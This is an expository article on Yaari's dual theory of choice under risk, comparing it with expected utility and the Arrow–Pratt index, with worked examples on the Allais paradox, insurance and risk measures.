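# Yaari's dual theory of choice under risk and its local index of absolute risk aversion

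## Expected utility, the risk premium and the Arrow–Pratt index

Menahem Yaari published the dual theory of choice under risk in 1987 as an alternative to expected utility, the standard theory in economics of how people value gambles. In both theories a person knows the probabilities she faces, and the payoffs are sums of money. Under expected utility she reweights the money, so that an extra dollar typically counts for less the richer she is, whereas in the dual theory she reweights the probabilities. Yaari also proposed a measure of how strongly such a person dislikes risk. It is the counterpart of the Arrow–Pratt index, which economists use under expected utility, and is hard to understand without knowing that index first.

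### Gambles and how to value them

A gamble here is any option with an uncertain payoff and known probabilities, such as a lottery ticket, a share or an uninsured house. We can describe it by its cumulative distribution function F, where F(x) is the probability of ending up with at most x. For example, a person who owns 100 and bets 10 on a fair coin ends up with 90 or 110, so F(x) is 0 for x below 90, ½ from 90 up to but not including 110, and 1 from 110 on. Two gambles with the same F count as the same gamble, even if one uses a coin and the other a series of dice.

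People turn down fair bets and pay more for insurance than the insurer expects to pay out, so they do not value a gamble at its mean. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed valuing a gamble by the average utility of its payoffs rather than their average amount. Discussions of risk nearly always concerned parlour games and gambling, where money was at stake, so it seemed natural to explain attitudes to risk by attitudes to money.

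In modern notation, a person with utility function U values a gamble at

EU = ∫ U(x) dF(x),

which for a gamble with finitely many payoffs is the sum of each payoff's utility times its probability. She prefers whichever gamble has the higher EU.

The argument that convinced economists that preferences should take this form came from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. It relies on the independence axiom, which says that mixing two gambles with a third in the same probabilities does not reverse a preference between them. Suppose a person likes gamble A at least as much as gamble B. She will roll a die and get the gamble she chose, A or B, on a six, and a third gamble C on any other number. By the axiom, she still likes the version with A at least as much as the version with B. As Stefánsson puts it in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, the rationale is that a preference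 between two lotteries should depend only on the features in which they differ, and C is common to both.

Expected utility satisfies the independence axiom. The mixture of A and C has the value p × EU(A) + (1 − p) × EU(C), and the mixture of B and C has the same second term, so that term cancels when the two are compared. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also includes the converse, which is harder to prove. If a person can rank all gambles, her ranking is transitive and satisfies independence, and her preferences do not jump when probabilities change slightly, then some U exists that reproduces her choices. Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Outside options and risk attitude*, give the theorem and add that two functions U and V describe the same preferences exactly when V = aU + b for some positive a and some b. Utility, like temperature, therefore has an arbitrary zero and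 an arbitrary unit.

### The price of a risk

The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount a person finds just as good as the gamble. Under expected utility, it is the amount c for which U(c) equals the gamble's expected utility. The risk premium is the gamble's mean minus its certainty equivalent. For a zero-mean risk added to a person's wealth, it is the most she would pay to be rid of the risk.

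Suppose the person in the example has logarithmic utility, U(x) = ln x. Her certainty equivalent solves ln c = ½ ln 90 + ½ ln 110, so c = √(90 × 110) = √9900 ≈ 99.499. Her wealth without the bet is 100, so she would pay up to about 0.501 to avoid a coin flip that wins or loses 10.

The premium is positive because the logarithm is concave. Its slope falls as wealth rises, so losing 10 would lower her utility more than winning 10 would raise it. Concavity of U is equivalent to a non-negative premium for every gamble. It is also equivalent to a condition that looks stronger, that a person with utility U never prefers the riskier of two gambles with the same mean. This condition requires a definition of when one gamble is riskier than another.

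A mean-preserving spread moves probability outwards from the middle of a distribution and leaves its mean unchanged. In *Increasing Risk*, Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970) proved that three ways of saying that a gamble Y is riskier than a gamble X with the same mean are equivalent: Y comes from X by a sequence of mean-preserving spreads (or as the limit of such sequences); Y is X plus noise, meaning a further risk that has mean zero whatever X turns out to be; and everyone with a concave U prefers X. They also gave a test in terms of the distribution functions. If X has the function F and Y has G, the area under G up to any point must be at least as large as the area under F up to that point, and the two areas must be equal over the whole range. So an expected-utility maximiser who would always take the mean of a gamble over the gamble itself also dislikes every mean-preserving spread.

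A risk-averse person will not always pay more to avoid the bet with the higher variance. The person with logarithmic utility would pay about 0.50 to avoid the coin flip for 10, which has a variance of 100. She would pay about 1.40 to avoid a different fair bet, with a 1% chance of losing 90 and a 99% chance of gaining about 0.91, even though its variance is only about 82. Neither bet is a mean-preserving spread of the other, so people with different concave utility functions can rank them differently.

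### Deriving the index

Variance does come into its own for small risks. Write w for wealth and ε for a risk with mean zero and variance σ². The premium π solves

U(w − π) = E[U(w + ε)],

where E stands for the expected value. In general this equation has no closed solution, but a Taylor expansion around w gives a good approximation. On the left, to first order,

U(w − π) ≈ U(w) − π U′(w).

On the right, to second order,

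E[U(w + ε)] ≈ U(w) + E[ε] U′(w) + ½ E[ε²] U″(w) = U(w) + ½ σ² U″(w).

The term in U′ drops out on the right because ε has mean zero. Stopping at different orders on the two sides looks careless, but π turns out to be of the size of σ², so the next term on the left, in π², is of the size of σ⁴ and too small to matter. Setting the two sides equal gives

π ≈ ½ × σ² × (−U″(w)/U′(w)).

The last factor is the Arrow–Pratt index of absolute risk aversion. For logarithmic utility, U′ = 1/w and U″ = −1/w², so the index is 1/w, or 0.01 at a wealth of 100. The coin flip for 10 has variance 100, so the formula gives a premium of ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5, against the exact 0.501. For a coin flip for 50, the formula gives 12.5 and the exact premium is about 13.4, so the approximation is noticeably off but still useful.

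Eeckhoudt and Laeven (2016), in *Dual Moments and Risk Attitudes*, value the formula because it separates the variance, which depends only on the bet, from the index, which depends on the person and her current wealth. The exact premium mixes the two together. U″ measures how fast the utility of an extra dollar falls, and −½σ²U″ is the utility she loses from bearing the risk. Dividing by U′, the utility of an extra dollar, converts that loss into dollars.

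The division also removes the arbitrary unit of utility. If V = aU + b with a > 0, then V′ = aU′ and V″ = aU″, so a cancels in the ratio. U″ alone would not measure risk aversion, because doubling U doubles U″ without changing any choice. The index still determines U up to the choice of zero and unit. It is minus the derivative of ln U′, so integrating its negative, exponentiating and integrating again recovers U. For instance, if the index equals the same positive number γ at every wealth level, then U(x) = −e^(−γx), up to the same choice of zero and unit.

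The premium grows with the square of the stake because the variance does. Cutting the stake of the coin flip from 10 to 1 lowers the premium from 0.5 to 0.005. Arrow concluded from this that if U is smooth, a person will take a small enough share of any bet with a positive mean, however risk-averse she is, because the expected gain shrinks in proportion to the share and the premium shrinks much faster.

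A person's aversion to the same risk can also be measured as a probability instead of an amount of money. The probability premium is the extra probability of winning that would make a person willing to take a symmetric bet. Eeckhoudt and Laeven (2015), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large under Rank-Dependent Utility*, recall that for a bet of ±e it is approximately ¼ × e × (−U″/U′). It therefore depends on the same index as the risk premium. For the person with logarithmic utility and a stake of 10, the probability premium is 0.025, so she needs a 52.5% chance of winning to take the bet.

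Arrow and John Pratt arrived at the index independently in the 1960s, but the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti had written about it in 1952. The finance scholar Mark Rubinstein credited him with the notion of absolute risk aversion, its link to premia for small bets and the case of a constant index, all more than a decade before Arrow and Pratt. Kadane and Bellone (2009), in *De Finetti on Risk Aversion*, examined how much of this credit de Finetti deserves and corrected some minor errors in his work.

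### From small risks to all risks

So far the index only concerns small bets around one level of wealth. It is so useful because of a theorem in Pratt's 1964 paper, *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, which extends it to large risks. The theorem concerns two people with smooth, increasing utility functions U₁ and U₂. The second person's index is at least as high as the first person's at every wealth level if and only if, at every wealth level, she will pay at least as large a premium to avoid every risk. Both conditions are equivalent to U₂ being a concave transformation of U₁, that is, U₂ = T(U₁) for some increasing concave function T.

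The proof is short enough to sketch. Differentiating U₂ = T(U₁) twice and dividing gives

−U₂″/U₂′ = −U₁″/U₁′ − (T″/T′) × U₁′.

Since T′ and U₁′ are positive, the second person's index is at least as high as the first's at every wealth level exactly when T″ is never positive, which makes T concave. If T is concave, Jensen's inequality (the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average) implies that the second person's certainty equivalent for any gamble is at most the first person's, so her premium is at least as high. Conversely, if her premium is at least as high for every gamble, her index cannot be lower at any wealth level, because by the approximation she would then pay the lower premium for a small enough risk there. Curello and colleagues note that Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya had proved the link between concave transformations and certainty equivalents in 1934,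 as pure mathematics without reference to gambles.

Square-root utility has the index 1/(2w), half that of logarithmic utility at every wealth level, and ln x = 2 ln √x is a concave function of √x. At a wealth of 100, someone with square-root utility pays about 0.25 to avoid the coin flip for 10, half what someone with logarithmic utility pays.

The theorem concerns a choice between a risk and a sure amount, but often a person can only swap one risk for a lesser one. Ross (1981), in *Some Stronger Measures of Risk Aversion in the Small and the Large*, argued that the Arrow–Pratt ordering is generally too weak for comparisons of that kind. He proposed a stricter ordering and applied it to standard problems in insurance and finance where the Arrow–Pratt measures give ambiguous results.

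### What "small" means

A small variance does not guarantee that the Arrow–Pratt approximation is accurate. Ewald (2026) considered a person who faces a fixed loss a with probability p, and otherwise a gain just large enough to make the bet fair. As p goes to zero, so do the gain, the variance and the premium, but the ratio of the true premium to the Arrow–Pratt premium does not go to 1. For example, suppose a person with logarithmic utility and wealth of 100 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 50. Her true premium is about 0.0193, while the formula gives 0.0125. By Ewald's general result, the ratio stays at about 1.5 however unlikely the loss becomes. For a person with a constant index, the formula is always too low for these risks, and the gap widens with the size of the loss.

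This happens because the Taylor expansion treats U as a parabola around current wealth. The parabola is accurate near 100 but poor at 50, and it stays poor at 50 however rare the loss is. Pratt excluded such cases by assuming that the mean of |ε|³ is of smaller order than the variance, whereas in Ewald's example both are proportional to p. Ewald also contends that the assumption fails for an ordinary normally distributed risk, but this is a mistake, because the mean of |ε|³ is then of the order of σ³, which is smaller than σ² when σ is small.

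The standard repair, which Ewald takes from Christian Gollier's 2001 treatment, replaces a fixed risk ε with kε and lets k go to zero. If π(k) is the premium for kε, differentiating its defining equation twice at k = 0 gives exactly π′(0) = 0 and π″(0) = σ² × (−U″(w)/U′(w)), so the Arrow–Pratt formula is the leading term in k. Under expected utility, a small risk is therefore one whose payoffs all leave wealth close to its current level, even if some gain or loss is certain. A homeowner's risk of fire is instead a large loss with a low probability, and if her utility is roughly logarithmic, the formula will understate what she would pay for insurance.

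## The dual theory: axioms and formula

Under expected utility, the curvature of U determines both how much a person dislikes risk and how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as she gets richer. Yaari (1987), in *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk*, called these two attitudes "horses of different colors". Losing a sheep hurts a poor farmer more than a rich one even when neither faces any uncertainty, and this is different from disliking uncertainty about how many sheep there will be next year. Expected utility cannot represent a person who dislikes risk but values every dollar equally, because her U would be a straight line and she would be indifferent to risk. Yaari wanted a theory that could represent the two attitudes separately.

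He also had an empirical reason. People's choices systematically violate the independence axiom, most famously in the problems that the French economist Maurice Allais posed in 1953. Yaari expected his theory to predict better in some areas and worse in others.

The mean of a gamble is linear in both its payoffs and its probabilities. Machina, in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, describes expected utility as giving up linearity in payoffs and keeping linearity in probabilities. The dual theory values a gamble linearly in its payoffs but not in its probabilities.

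### The axioms

Yaari described a gamble X by the probability of getting more than each amount, G(t) = P(X > t), which is 1 − F(t). He let payoffs run from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for some largest possible prize, so nobody can lose more than she has. The area under the graph of G is then the gamble's mean. EconPort's *The Dual Theory*, an entry in an online handbook, lists five axioms, and expected utility with a continuous, increasing U satisfies the first four:

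- Neutrality: a person is indifferent between two gambles with the same G.
- Complete weak order: she can compare any two gambles, and her ranking is transitive.
- Continuity: a strict preference survives small changes to the gambles, where the distance between two gambles is the area between their graphs.
- Monotonicity: if X gives at least as high a chance as Y of exceeding every amount t, she likes X at least as much as Y.

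The approach does not depend on her being able to compare every pair of gambles. Maccheroni's *Yaari dual theory without the completeness axiom* extends the theory to people who leave some pairs unranked. The resulting rankings include second-order stochastic dominance, on which all expected-utility maximisers with an increasing, concave U agree.

The dual theory differs from expected utility theory in its fifth axiom, where Yaari replaced independence for mixtures of probabilities with independence for mixtures of payments. For example, gamble X pays 0 or 100 on a fair coin flip, and gamble Y pays 40 for sure. An equal mixture of their probabilities pays 0 with probability ¼, 40 with probability ½ and 100 with probability ¼. An equal mixture of their payments averages what X and Y pay, so it pays 20 or 70, each with probability ½.

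To mix payments in general, Yaari used the inverse distribution function. F⁻¹(p) is the payoff that sits at position p when the outcomes run from worst to best, so F⁻¹(½) is the median. The mixture of X and Z with weights a and 1 − a is the gamble whose inverse distribution function is

a F_X⁻¹(p) + (1 − a) F_Z⁻¹(p).

On a graph of F, with money on the horizontal axis and probability on the vertical axis, mixing probabilities averages two curves vertically, while mixing payments averages them horizontally. The dual independence axiom requires that if a person likes X at least as much as Y, she also likes the payment mixture of X and Z at least as much as the payment mixture of Y and Z, for every Z and every a between 0 and 1.

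### Gambles that rise and fall together

The same axiom has a more concrete form in terms of what a person receives in each state of the world. Two gambles X and Y are comonotonic if, for any two states s and s′,

(X(s) − X(s′)) × (Y(s) − Y(s′)) ≥ 0,

so that X never goes up between two states while Y goes down. One can then sort the states from worst to best for both gambles at once. Adding the payoffs state by state gives the same result as adding the inverse distribution functions, which means that dual independence is ordinary independence for payments, restricted to comonotonic gambles: if X, Y and Z are comonotonic and she likes X at least as much as Y, she likes aX + (1 − a)Z at least as much as aY + (1 − a)Z.

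The condition can also be stated in terms of prices. In Guriev's *On Microfoundations of the Dual Theory of Choice* (1999), the value of the sum of two comonotonic gambles is the sum of their values. Guriev's intuition is that if neither gamble can hedge the other, the decision maker should pay as much for the pair as for the two bought separately. *Distortion Risk Measures and Elicitability* (2014) proves that, given the other axioms, independence and additivity for comonotonic gambles are equivalent.

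The independence axiom must be restricted to comonotonic gambles. Let X pay 100 if a fair coin lands heads and Y pay 100 if it lands tails, with each paying nothing otherwise. By neutrality, a person is indifferent between X and Y. Averaging the payoffs of X with those of X gives X again, while averaging the payoffs of Y with those of X gives 50 whichever way the coin lands. If independence held for all gambles, she would have to be indifferent between the coin flip for 100 and a sure 50.

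The same argument works for any gamble with n equally likely payoffs. Rotating the payoffs among the n states produces n gambles that she likes equally, and their average pays the mean in every state. Unrestricted independence for payments would therefore make her value every such gamble at its mean, and continuity would extend this to all other gambles. The restriction allows risk aversion because it drops the axiom exactly where one gamble can offset another.

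Hedging also matters in the betting argument for consistent beliefs. A Dutch book is a set of individually acceptable bets that together guarantee a loss. Diecidue and Wakker (2002) argued that a person who reweights probabilities may reasonably accept a Dutch book unless its bets are comonotonic. When payoffs are measured in utility, avoiding comonotonic Dutch books is necessary and sufficient for a model like the dual theory, even without given probabilities.

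### The formula

Yaari proved that a person's preferences satisfy the five axioms if and only if there is a continuous, non-decreasing function f for which she ranks gambles by

V(X) = ∫ f(P(X > t)) dt,

where t runs from 0 to the largest payoff. The weighting function f has f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. If f(p) = p, the formula gives the mean. A sure amount c exceeds every t below c with probability 1, so its value is c. V is therefore already a sum of money, the certainty equivalent, whereas expected utility first has to pass through U and back.

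If losses are possible, the formula gains a second term:

V(X) = ∫₀^∞ f(P(X > t)) dt − ∫₋∞^0 [1 − f(P(X > t))] dt.

For a gamble with payoffs x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ, the integral becomes a sum over layers of money. The person receives x₁ in any case. She gets the next layer, x₂ − x₁, with probability P(X ≥ x₂), and so on:

V(X) = x₁ + f(P(X ≥ x₂)) × (x₂ − x₁) + … + f(P(X ≥ xₙ)) × (xₙ − xₙ₋₁).

Collecting the terms in each payoff turns this into a weighted average, in which the weight on xᵢ is

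f(P(X ≥ xᵢ)) − f(P(X > xᵢ)).

Suppose f(p) = p² and a gamble pays 0, 50 or 100 with probability ⅓ each. The chance of at least 50 is ⅔, which f turns into 4/9, and the chance of 100 is ⅓, which f turns into 1/9. The weights on 0, 50 and 100 are therefore 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, and the gamble is worth about 27.8, against a mean of 50. A payoff's weight depends on its rank as well as its probability. If the gamble instead paid 50, 100 or 150 with the same probabilities, 50 would be the worst outcome and its weight would rise from 3/9 to 5/9.

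If p is the probability that a gamble pays more than t, then p² is the probability that two independent draws from the gamble both exceed t. A person with f(p) = p² therefore values a gamble at the expected value of the smaller of two independent draws.

Many authors weight the probability of getting at most an amount instead. Eeckhoudt and Laeven (2021), in *Probability Premium and Attitude Towards Probability*, write the dual theory as

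V(X) = ∫ x dh(F(x)).

The two versions agree when h(p) = 1 − f(1 − p). If f(p) = p², then h(p) = 2p − p², and the worse half of the outcomes gets a total weight of h(½) = ¾. When h has a derivative, the formula is also a weighted average of the inverse distribution function,

V(X) = ∫₀¹ h′(p) F⁻¹(p) dp,

with h′(p) = f′(1 − p). For h(p) = 2p − p², the weight h′(p) is 2 − 2p. It falls from 2 at the very worst outcome through 1 at the median to 0 at the very best. A person whose weights fall in this way, or equivalently whose f is convex, dislikes every mean-preserving spread.

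The function h also gives the most a person would pay to be rid of an uncertain loss L, which is ∫ h(P(L > t)) dt. With h(p) = 2p − p², she would pay up to 19.90 to insure against a 1% chance of losing 1,000, nearly twice the expected loss of 10. *Willingness to pay, surplus and Insurance policy under dual theory* (2022) uses the discrete formula to calculate what she would pay just to make a loss less likely. For a loss of 1,000, cutting the probability from 2% to 1% is worth 1,000 × (f(0.99) − f(0.98)), or 19.70, to her, regardless of her wealth.

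### Why the axioms lead to it

Yaari's proof applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem with the roles of payments and probabilities exchanged. With payments between 0 and 1, the graph of G lies in a square, with payments on the horizontal axis and probabilities on the vertical axis. Swapping the axes gives another decreasing curve in the same square, which can be read as describing an imaginary gamble whose prizes are probabilities. In this gamble, a level t is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and the prize is the probability that the real gamble X pays more than t.

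Averaging the payments of two real gambles averages the probabilities of their imaginary counterparts. Dual independence for the real gambles is therefore ordinary independence for the imaginary ones, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives a utility function f for the imaginary prizes, which are themselves probabilities. The expected utility of the imaginary gamble is the average of f(P(X > t)) over all levels t, which is Yaari's integral.

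For example, divide the payoffs of the earlier three-outcome gamble by 100, so that it pays 0, ½ or 1. The payoff exceeds t with probability ⅔ if t is below ½, and with probability ⅓ if t is between ½ and 1. The imaginary gamble is a coin flip between the prizes ⅔ and ⅓. With f(p) = p² as the utility function, its expected utility is ½ × 4/9 + ½ × 1/9 = 5/18, and multiplying by 100 gives 27.8 again.

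Guriev's proof uses prices instead. Suppose there are n equally likely states, so a gamble is a list of n payoffs sorted from worst to best. Adding comonotonic gambles adds their sorted lists, and the axioms imply that the value of the sum is the sum of the values. A continuous function with this property must be a weighted sum of the entries, with one fixed weight for each position in the list. Monotonicity rules out negative weights. Because a sure dollar is worth a dollar, the weights add up to 1. The sum of the weights on the best k positions is f(k/n).

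For gambles with infinitely many outcomes, the corresponding step uses a standard theorem about linear functions on spaces of functions, and h′(p) replaces the list of weights. Guriev's version allows payoffs that are unbounded above and below, as long as the mean is finite. It requires h′ to be bounded, which excludes f(p) = √p, for instance. If P(X > t) = t^(−1.5) for t above 1, the mean of X is 3, but a person with f(p) = √p would assign X an infinite value.

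*Common Mathematical Foundations of Expected Utility and Dual Utility Theories* (Dentcheva and Ruszczyński, 2012) derives expected utility from linearity in distribution functions and the dual theory from linearity in their inverses. Diecidue and Wakker point out that John Weymark had published a theorem almost identical to Yaari's earlier, in 1981, in work on income inequality.

### Sure money and larger stakes

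The two theories can agree on the value of a gamble and then disagree once the gamble changes. Suppose one person follows the dual theory with f(p) = p², and another follows expected utility with U(x) = √x. Both are offered a 50/50 gamble on 0 or 100. The dual-theory person values it at f(½) × 100 = 25. The other person's expected utility is ½ × √100 = 5, which is the utility of a sure 25, so that person also values the gamble at 25.

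Adding 100 to both outcomes gives a gamble that pays 100 or 200. Its value under the dual theory is 100 + ¼ × 100 = 125. Under expected utility it is the square of ½ × (√100 + √200), about 145.7. The dual-theory person would still give up 25 of the mean to avoid the risk, but the expected-utility person would now give up only about 4.3, because the square root is much straighter between 100 and 200 than between 0 and 100.

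Two properties hold for every weighting function:

V(X + c) = V(X) + c for any sure amount c, and V(aX) = a V(X) for any a ≥ 0.

In the dual theory, adding c to every payoff of a gamble adds c to its certainty equivalent, and multiplying every payoff by a > 0 multiplies the certainty equivalent by a. Both properties hold because the certainty equivalent is a weighted average of the quantiles F⁻¹, and each quantile changes in the same way as the payoffs. An expected-utility maximiser with U(x) = −e^(−γx) has the first property, and one with U(x) = √x has the second. Only those with a linear U have both, and they are indifferent to risk. The dual theory allows a person to have both and be risk-averse.

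*Price Impact of Health Insurance* (Di Giovan Paolo and Higueras, 2025) applies the theory to patients who buy insurance from a monopolist. The theory is easy to work with here because a premium paid up front lowers a patient's value by exactly that amount, without changing how she feels about the remaining risk. This assumption is strong for real households, since it implies that a millionaire and a student with the same f would pay the same to avoid a coin flip for 500.

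The additivity does not extend to independent risks. Suppose two bets each pay 0 or 100 on a fair coin, and let f(p) = p², so that each bet alone is worth 25. If both win on the same side of the same coin, the pair pays 0 or 200 and is worth 50. If one wins exactly when the other loses, the pair pays 100 for sure. With two separate coins, the pair pays 0, 100 or 200 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, and it is worth 100 × 9/16 + 100 × 1/16 = 62.5. Independent bets partly offset each other, so the second adds 37.5 to the value of the first.

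As a result, an unrelated risk can reverse a choice. This person prefers a sure 30 to one such bet, which she values at 25. If she already holds an independent bet of the same kind, she values that bet plus the sure 30 at 55 and the two bets together at 62.5, so she now prefers the second bet to the sure 30. *Additive consistency of risk measures and its application to risk-averse routing* (2013) proves that, within the dual theory, only people who value gambles at their mean are immune to such reversals. Under expected utility, someone with a constant Arrow–Pratt index is immune too.

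### The Allais paradox and its mirror image

In the common-ratio form of Allais's problem, a person first chooses between 3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of 4,000, then between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. In the second choice, both winning probabilities are divided by four. Under expected utility, with U(0) set to 0, this also divides both expected utilities by four, so anyone who prefers the sure 3,000 must also prefer the 25% chance of 3,000. When Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky put these choices to 95 people in the 1970s, 80% took the sure 3,000, but 65% preferred the 20% chance of 4,000.

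Researchers still debate how common the reversal is. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, found it in 41% of 143 experiments and the opposite reversal in 7%, using a test that allows for random error in people's choices.

In the dual theory, a chance p of winning x is worth f(p) × x. One example is f(p) = p/(2 − p).

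| Option | f(p) = p/(2 − p) | f(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for sure | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 4,000 at 80% | 2,667 | 2,560 |
| 3,000 at 25% | 429 | 187.5 |
| 4,000 at 20% | 444 | 160 |

The person with f(p) = p/(2 − p) takes the sure 3,000 and then switches to the 20% chance of 4,000, as most of Kahneman and Tversky's subjects did. The person with f(p) = p² takes the safer option both times. To produce the reversal, f has to satisfy

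f(0.8) < ¾ < f(0.2)/f(0.25).

For f(p) = p/(2 − p), the outer two numbers are 0.667 and 0.778. For p², both are 0.64. They are equal for every power of p, so no power function can produce the reversal. To produce it, f must make the drop from 25% to 20% matter less than the drop from 100% to 80%, although both reduce the chance of winning by a fifth.

*The Probability Weighting Function* (Prelec, 1998) gives axioms for functions that do this, including f(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α) with α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.65, the four options are worth 3,000, 2,743, 871 and 1,024, which again gives the usual reversal. A person with this function also overweights small probabilities and would pay about 6.7 for a 1% chance of 100, so she is not always risk-averse.

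Allais's original amounts are harder to accommodate. He offered 1 million for sure, or a 10% chance of 5 million with an 89% chance of 1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people choose the sure million. They then prefer a 10% chance of 5 million to an 11% chance of 1 million, which expected utility rules out. Under the dual theory, taking the sure million requires

1 − f(0.99) > 4 × f(0.10).

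To produce the original Allais pattern, the 1% risk of losing a million must outweigh a 10% chance of gaining four million more, and the dual theory values four million exactly four times as much as one. The function p/(2 − p) does not meet this condition, since it gives a weighted loss of 0.02 and a weighted gain of 0.21. Guriev examined the simplest risk-averse case, with one high weight for all bad outcomes and one low weight for all good ones. There, a dollar in a bad state must count more than 40 times as much as a dollar in a good state. The dual theory can therefore produce the pattern only for people with an extreme fear of the worst outcome.

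The theory also creates its own paradox. Multiplying every payoff in a choice by the same positive number multiplies each option's value by that number, and adding the same amount to every payoff adds that amount to each value, so the theory predicts that neither change affects what a person chooses. Cox, Sadiraj and Schmidt, in *Paradoxes and Mechanisms for Choice under Risk*, call violations of these predictions the dual common ratio effect and the dual common consequence effect. In one of their pairs, a person chooses between $6 for sure and an 80% chance of $10. Another pair adds $12 to every outcome, so she chooses between $18 for sure and a gamble that pays $22 with probability 80% and $12 otherwise.

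The dual theory implies the same choice in both pairs, whatever f is. Someone who took the sure $6 and then gambled once she was certain of at least $12 would contradict it. Expected utility allows this switch. With U(x) = x^0.4, the sure $6 has utility 2.05 and the gamble 2.01, but after the addition the sure $18 has utility 3.18 and the gamble 3.30. Yaari remarked that such pairs could refute his theory just as Allais's had refuted expected utility.

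### A risk-neutral firm that behaves this way

Guriev defended linearity in payoffs for firms rather than households. Households probably value an extra dollar less as they grow richer, but a firm has less reason to, since the earnings of one project should not change the value of a dollar from another. Firms still buy insurance and diversify, however. Guriev showed how a firm that cares only about expected discounted cash can rank projects by Yaari's formula.

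The firm's bank charges more for loans than it pays on deposits. Let a dollar deposited grow to Rs by the next period and a dollar borrowed cost Rl, and let Δ be the factor by which the firm discounts the next period, with Rs < Δ < Rl. The firm knows the distribution of a project's return X but must decide how much cash C to withdraw before it learns X. If X exceeds C, it deposits the difference, and if X falls short, it borrows. It therefore chooses C to maximise

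C + (1/Δ) × E[Rs × max(X − C, 0) − Rl × max(C − X, 0)].

Raising C by a dollar gains a dollar now. It costs Rl/Δ if the firm turns out to be short of cash and Rs/Δ if it has cash to spare. The best C balances these and satisfies, for a continuous distribution,

F(C) = p\*, where p\* = (Δ − Rs)/(Rl − Rs).

C is therefore a fixed quantile of X. Substituting it back gives a weighted average of the payoffs, with weight Rl/Δ on the worst fraction p\* of outcomes and weight Rs/Δ on the rest. This is Yaari's formula with an h′ that takes only two values.

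For example, suppose deposits pay 2%, loans cost 14% and the firm discounts at 5%. Then p\* = 0.03/0.12 = 0.25, the weight on the worst quarter of outcomes is 1.14/1.05 ≈ 1.086, and the weight on the other three quarters is 1.02/1.05 ≈ 0.971. If a project returns 80 or 120 with equal probability, the firm withdraws 80 and deposits any surplus. The project is then worth about 99.43 to the firm, 0.57 less than its mean return. If the firm instead withdrew 100 and borrowed when the return was 80, the project would be worth about 98.86.

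The result depends on the firm choosing C before it sees X. If it could see X first, it would withdraw exactly X and be risk-neutral. If someone else had fixed C in advance, the firm would maximise expected utility, with a utility function that has a kink at C. Guriev obtained the same weights in a model with infinitely many periods. He also noted that a tax on profits with no relief for losses has the same effect as a gap between interest rates.

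The derivation covers only a special case of the dual theory. Guriev also let interest rates vary with the amount borrowed or saved and proved that, under mild technical conditions, only the two-rate schedule makes the firm follow Yaari's formula. A smooth weighting function such as p² cannot be derived this way.

### The same formula elsewhere

Actuaries and financial mathematicians use Yaari's functional to price and measure risks rather than to describe preferences. For a loss L, the integral ∫ h(P(L > t)) dt is a distortion risk measure, called a distortion premium when an insurer charges it. The function h distorts the probability of large losses upwards, so the price includes a margin above the expected loss.

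In finance, Carlo Acerbi introduced spectral risk measures in 2002. They are weighted averages of the quantiles of a portfolio's return, with a minus sign so that a larger number means more risk. The weights are non-negative, add up to 1 and never rise from worse outcomes to better ones. Apart from the sign, this is V with a non-increasing h′, so each spectral risk measure corresponds to a dual-theory person who dislikes mean-preserving spreads. The best-known one is expected shortfall, the average loss in a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst 5%, with zero weight on all others. Guriev's firm combines this idea with the mean, and in the example it values a project at about 97.1% of its mean plus 2.9% of its average return in the worst quarter of outcomes.

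The formula is a Choquet integral, named after Gustave Choquet, who developed it in the 1950s for set functions that need not add up like probabilities. Such a function ν, called a capacity, assigns 0 to the empty event and 1 to the whole space, and never decreases when an event is enlarged. The Choquet integral is the ordinary formula for the mean with ν(X > t) in place of P(X > t). Yaari's V is the case where the capacity is a transformed probability, ν = f(P).

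In 1986 David Schmeidler proved, without requiring known probabilities, that a way of valuing gambles is a Choquet integral exactly when it is monotone, gives a sure payoff of 1 the value 1, and is additive for comonotonic gambles. Van Oosten and Wang (2025), in *Choquet rank-dependent utility with an exogenous unambiguous source*, study people who know the probabilities of some events but not of others. In one of their models, preferences reduce to Yaari's theory wherever the probabilities are known.

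## Risk aversion in the dual theory

In the dual theory an extra dollar counts the same at every level of wealth, so any dislike of risk must come from the shape of f. The condition on f depends on how risk aversion is defined. Weak risk aversion means preferring to receive the mean of any gamble for sure rather than take the gamble. Strong risk aversion means disliking every mean-preserving spread. Under expected utility both are equivalent to a concave U, which is why many economists treated them as the same. In the dual theory they put different conditions on f, and a weakly risk-averse person may still choose the riskier of two gambles with the same mean.

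### Disliking every spread

Take a gamble in which two of the payoffs have the same probability p. Spread them by lowering the smaller payoff by δ and raising the larger one by δ, where δ is too small to change the order of the payoffs. Let a be the probability of getting more than the smaller payoff and b the probability of getting more than the larger one, so that b + p ≤ a. The weight on the smaller payoff is f(a + p) − f(a), and the weight on the larger one is f(b + p) − f(b). The spread therefore changes the gamble's value by

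δ × {[f(b + p) − f(b)] − [f(a + p) − f(a)]}.

Each square bracket is the rise of f over a step of length p, and the step for the smaller payoff lies further to the right. If f is convex, f rises at least as much over that step as over the other, so the person loses at least as much on the smaller payoff as she gains on the larger one. Sequences of such spreads, together with their limits, produce every mean-preserving spread, so she weakly dislikes them all.

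If f is not convex, it has two neighbouring intervals of equal length where it rises more over the left one. For a gamble with payoffs at those two positions, she likes a spread that takes money from the payoff on the flatter part of f and adds it to the payoff on the steeper part. Strong risk aversion therefore holds exactly when f is convex, or equivalently when h is concave. For example, if f(p) = p² and there are four equally likely payoffs, the weights from worst to best are 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16, so moving a dollar from the second-worst payoff to the second-best lowers the gamble's value to her by 12.5 cents.

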